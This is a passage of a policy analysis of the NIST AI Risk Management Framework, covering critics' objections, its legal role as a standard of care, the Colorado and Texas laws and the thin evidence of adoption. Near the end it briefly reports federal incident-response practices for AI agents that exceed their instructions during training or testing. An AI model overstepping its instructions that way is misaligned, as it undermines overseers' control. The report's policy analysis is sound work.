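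The association also wanted separate levels for low, moderate and high risk, and objected to a "one size fits all" approach. Newman considered the framework's breadth a strength because every AI system can benefit from risk management. She pointed out that NIST tells users to deal with the highest risks most urgently. This answers the objection that the framework treats all risks alike, but each organization still ranks its own risks, so two test publishers could put the same essay-scoring program at different levels and both be following the framework.

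Finally, the association had submitted a profile for its industry and received no response. NIST left sectors and organizations to write their own profiles, so test publishers could use theirs without permission. They wanted NIST to adopt the profile, which would have given it more authority with customers and lawmakers.

The association thought the new definition of an AI system was more precise than the draft's, but still wanted NIST to exclude ordinary software that automates manual tasks. It also found the advice on testing systems throughout their life cycle useful, even for companies that buy their AI from others.

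The test publishers' association feared that states would impose "overly burdensome" requirements on its members if there were no suitable national framework, and it was working with the Chamber to promote one. It wanted voluntary guidance detailed enough to discourage binding rules, whereas EPIC thought voluntary guidance left too much to companies.

### Brookings on NIST's earlier frameworks

The Brookings commentary, published in February 2023, offered the fullest defense of a voluntary framework. Its author, a former leader of the Commerce Department, was sympathetic to NIST and called it "a shining example of what government can do at its best". The author still considered the framework incomplete, and compared its functions and subcategories to clues in a treasure hunt that each organization has to piece together.

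The author argued that the framework's non-binding status could be "a feature, not a drawback." A law has to define exactly which systems it covers, and a definition that is too broad or too narrow can do harm. The European Union was struggling with this in its proposed AI Act, which the European Commission estimated would regulate only 5 to 15 percent of AI systems. NIST could address every kind of organization because none had to comply, and it could revise the framework more easily than a legislature could amend a law.

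The commentary then compared two earlier NIST frameworks. By 2023 a large majority of American companies had applied the 2014 Cybersecurity Framework, according to Brookings, as had foreign organizations such as the Bank of England and Siemens, and it had been translated into 15 languages. The 2020 Privacy Framework had much less influence. When it came out, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and California's privacy law were already in effect, and many American companies had built compliance programs around them.

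Brookings concluded that the AI RMF was more like the Cybersecurity Framework because it arrived before major AI laws took effect. Timing is a reasonable explanation for the difference, but two cases are too few to establish it. The Cybersecurity Framework is also not entirely voluntary. The federal government requires its own agencies to use it, 20 states have done the same, and regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission treat it as a benchmark. Some of its success may have come from the kind of outside pressure that the Future of Life Institute wanted for AI.

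The author did not regard voluntary guidance as a permanent substitute for law. Before the Cybersecurity Framework existed, the author had considered broad federal cybersecurity legislation premature. The framework's wide use then helped build a consensus on basic practices that Congress could write into law. If AI followed the same path, EPIC might eventually get binding rules, but it would object to the wait, since people could lose jobs or loans because of faulty systems in the meantime.

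### Burt and the standard of care

Andrew Burt, a founder of the law firm BNH.AI, thought the framework could gain legal force without new legislation. In AIwire's *NIST Puts AI Risk Management on the Map with New Framework*, he called its voluntary status an advantage and predicted that "it's going to set the standard of care." In American negligence law, the standard of care is the caution a reasonable person or company would use in the circumstances. Someone who sues over an injury generally has to show that the defendant fell short of it.

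Burt said that AI had few clear legal standards, so a plaintiff could use the framework in their place. For example, if a lender never tested its software for errors and the software wrongly rejected thousands of applicants, their lawyer could point to NIST's advice on testing and ask why the lender had ignored it. Burt expected this argument to be easy to make against companies whose practices were "wildly divergent" from the framework.

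The framework would be harder to use against a company that followed part of it, because NIST tells organizations to choose what suits them. A defendant could argue that it had considered a subcategory and had good reasons to leave it out. Burt was also making a prediction, and cited no court decision to support it.

NIST did not claim this role for its guidance. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), a NIST report in the same series, states that it "does not establish any legal standard". Burt was one of its six authors. The disclaimer is compatible with his argument, because a court can treat a document as evidence of good practice even if its publisher never meant it as law.

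Burt had a stake in the outcome through both his work on that report and his firm's business. BNH.AI audited AI systems for clients, and he expected the framework to become the standard for such audits. If he was right about the courts, Crenshaw's reassurance to small businesses was incomplete, because a business that ignored the framework would face no regulator's penalty but might still have to defend that choice to a jury.

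## Evidence of voluntary use since the launch

NIST has produced most of the documents its officials promised at the launch, and two states have written its guidance into law. There is much less evidence that companies changed how they build or use AI.

### NIST's follow-through

NIST opened its Trustworthy and Responsible AI Resource Center on March 30, 2023, within the spring deadline Locascio had given. The center has a page of examples from organizations that use the framework, according to NIST's main page on the subject, *AI Risk Management Framework*. The examples can show how willing companies use the framework but not how common adoption is, and companies that tried it and gave up have little reason to send NIST a description.

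Locascio had thought the Playbook would probably change every six months. In a May fact sheet, NIST (2025) promised unspecified "enhancements" to the Playbook that would make the framework "more interactive and usable", but gave no date. NIST also invited readers to write profiles and again used hiring as the example. Givens had asked for more specific guidance on hiring software at the launch, and more than two years later NIST was still encouraging others to write it.

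The most substantial addition is a profile for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. President Biden called for the profile in an October 2023 executive order, and NIST published it on July 26, 2024. It describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, such as confidently stated falsehoods, and suggests actions that correspond to the framework's subcategories. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST still offers the profile.

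The profile partly addresses Thompson's complaint that the framework was too generic to help with a specific product. A company that makes a chatbot now has a list of likely failures to test for, but a bank that uses the chatbot to answer loan applicants still has to work out what those failures would mean for its customers.

Other profiles are at an earlier stage. On April 7, 2026, NIST released a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile, which would direct operators to particular risk management practices. NIST has also issued a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile and scheduled a workshop on it for January 2026. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG (2026) reports that this draft extends the Cybersecurity Framework to AI and that NIST expects organizations to use it with the AI RMF. KPMG adds that regulators might treat the voluntary profile as a benchmark for diligence,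 much as Burt predicted courts would treat the AI RMF.

NIST had also pledged to work with others on ways to evaluate the framework's effectiveness and to share the results. As of June 2026, its main page listed the resource center, the profiles and the comments on earlier drafts, but no such evaluation. The May 2025 fact sheet, in which NIST urges readers to "put the AI RMF into use", contains no results either. NIST may have published a study elsewhere, but one would expect it to mention good results in these places.

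### The revision and the change of name

In August 2026, NIST was still working on the revision that the White House AI Action Plan required. The web edition of *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) described a new version as "in progress" but gave no release date, and the site still published the 2023 text.

The effect of the instruction depends on how broadly NIST reads it. The most obvious target is the third category of the Govern function, where NIST asks organizations to prioritize workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in managing AI risk. In one subcategory, NIST recommends a team that is diverse in disciplines and expertise as well as demographics. NIST could drop the demographic part and still advise data scientists to work with lawyers and risk managers. That advice was the useful reply to Carlsson's worry about inexperienced managers.

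A broader reading would cover the executive summary, where NIST warns that AI systems without proper controls can worsen inequitable outcomes for individuals and communities. It could also affect the advice on fairness. A hospital that compares a diagnostic tool's error rates between ethnic groups is doing ordinary quality control and also checking for a kind of inequity. If NIST removed the fairness advice, adopters could follow the new version and miss a fault that the old one would have led them to find.

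Lucas had recommended the framework to companies because NIST developed it from the bottom up, but the revision began with the White House specifying subjects to delete.

The framework's name may change too. On September 29, 2026, President Trump issued an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, the order directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" but leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. NIST updated its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) the day after the order. The page uses the new term as its title but still lists the framework under its original name.

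### Colorado's reward for following the framework

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) gave the framework a role in a binding law. The act covered "deployers", companies that use high-risk AI systems to make or help make important decisions about consumers, such as whom to hire or lend to. They had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The framework came into this duty in three steps:

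1. A deployer had to run a risk management program that identified, documented and reduced the risks of discrimination.
2. The program had to be reasonable in light of the latest version of NIST's framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or another recognized framework at least as demanding as the act. The company's size, its AI systems and the sensitivity of its data also counted.
3. If the state attorney general took a deployer to court, the court would presume that it had used reasonable care, provided it had complied with the whole section on deployers' duties. The attorney general could still present evidence to the contrary.

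*Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, explains that deployers could demonstrate reasonable care with a program consistent with the NIST framework. The statute also required most deployers to complete impact assessments, review each system every year for discrimination, and give consumers notice and a chance to appeal. A lender that followed NIST's guidance closely could still have lost the presumption of reasonable care by not telling rejected applicants the reasons.

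Use of the framework under such a law is no longer voluntary in the sense the officials meant at the launch. Colorado made the program compulsory but let companies choose which framework to follow. A company's choice of NIST's framework would not alone show whether the company found it useful or its lawyers considered it the safest option in court.

Colorado replaced its AI law before the reward could have much effect. The deployers' duties were due to begin on February 1, 2026, but the state postponed them to June 30. A federal court blocked enforcement on April 27 while a legal challenge was pending (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*,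 2026).

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), focuses on informing people about automated decisions. A deployer must tell consumers when it uses the technology in an important decision and explain an unfavorable outcome in plain language within 30 days. It must also let them request human review, to the extent commercially reasonable. None of these duties refers to NIST. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon notes in *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* that the new law removes the obligation to maintain a risk management program.

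Advocates of binding rules opposed the change. The privacy group EPIC objected in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Brookings had suggested in 2023 that wide voluntary use could build support for putting basic practices into law. Colorado is a poor test of that idea because it legislated first and then withdrew the risk management requirement.

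Some companies may have adopted the framework between 2024 and 2026 to prepare for the original duties. A survey from those years could easily count their adoption as voluntary use.

### The Texas defense

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, offers a more limited reward. The act bans certain uses of AI, such as systems intended to encourage self-harm, and allows the state attorney general to seek civil penalties. A company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognized risk management framework. The AI RMF itself would probably qualify as another recognized framework, though the act doesn't name it.

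A company in Texas can ignore NIST's framework without breaking the law, so it faces less pressure to use it than it would have in Colorado. But it would give up one possible legal defense. The Future of Life Institute wanted insurers and government buyers to create a similar incentive.

Both legislatures referred to the latest version of NIST's guidance, so the federal revision could affect how their laws apply. If NIST shortens its advice on bias in the generative AI profile, a company could qualify for the Texas defense with a less thorough program, without a vote by the Texas legislature. The Action Plan's instruction concerns the AI RMF, so this would happen only if NIST also revised the profile.

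### Awareness, claimed use and changed practice

Surveys that ask whether a company "uses" the NIST framework can overstate adoption. A company could answer yes because its privacy officer consulted the framework once, because a policy cites it, or because the company delayed a product after a test NIST recommends. Only the delay is evidence that the framework changed a decision. Adoption percentages also circulate online without a named survey, so readers can't tell what they measure.

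Survey estimates of the framework's use depend as much on who is sampled as on what is asked. A survey of Credo AI's customers, for example, would probably find more users than a survey of all employers. A better survey would sample a wider range of companies, ask which subcategories they apply, and request an example of a decision that the framework changed.

In their own statements, companies usually do no more than claim to use the framework. At the launch, Graves welcomed initial statements from organizations "committing to use and promote the Framework", but few of those on NIST's Perspectives page describe a specific use or plan. Workday later made the clearest claim of actual use. Its chief technology officer, Jim Stratton, wrote on NIST's page that the company had found the framework "a concrete benchmark" for its approach to AI governance. This suggests that Workday compared its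 practices with the framework, although Stratton named no product that the company changed or withheld.

Internal records would be better evidence, and Colorado's original act would have created some. It let the attorney general require a deployer to hand over its risk management policy and impact assessments within 90 days. But it exempted those documents from the state's open records law, so outside researchers could not have obtained them that way.

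### Graves's six questions

Most of the available evidence concerns what governments and NIST have done with the framework, so it is more useful for some of Graves's questions than for others.

1. **Clarity and completeness.** The generative AI profile and the promised improvements to the Playbook suggest that NIST saw gaps in what it released in January 2023. They do not establish whether the documents have made a material difference to how organizations manage risk.

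2. **Smaller companies.** The evidence here is indirect. Colorado's 2024 act exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from the risk management program if they met certain conditions, including not training the system on their own data. Legislators apparently considered the program too heavy a burden for many small firms. The Chamber of Commerce promised to teach small businesses about the framework, but a promise of training does not show how many went on to use it.

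3. **Use across an enterprise.** Both of Workday's statements came from senior technology executives, so the framework has reached that level in at least one company. They leave open whether engineers, suppliers and customers use it in their daily work.

4. **The global market.** NIST now offers the framework in several languages, including Japanese and Arabic, and its crosswalks help companies compare it with foreign standards. Colorado's acceptance of ISO/IEC 42001 would also have let a company use an international standard as its yardstick instead of NIST's. None of this shows that an American company found it easier to sell AI products in the EU.

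5. **Incorporation into standards and guidelines.** This question has the most positive answer, because Texas refers to NIST's generative AI profile and NIST is designing new guidance to work with the AI RMF. Colorado's reversal is a reminder that legislators can remove such references. NIST does not always start from the AI RMF, either. In October 2026 it joined the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in publishing ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions during training or testing. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) builds on the Cybersecurity Framework and refers to its controls throughout. The test publishers had complained that the AI RMF had no such controls.

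6. **More trustworthy AI.** NIST has begun to build tools that could help answer what Graves called the key question. In July 2026 it introduced the AI Technology Evaluation, which uses exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas, according to Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. Researchers could use the grades to compare developers that follow the framework with developers that do not, if they also accounted for differences in money, skill and earlier safety work.
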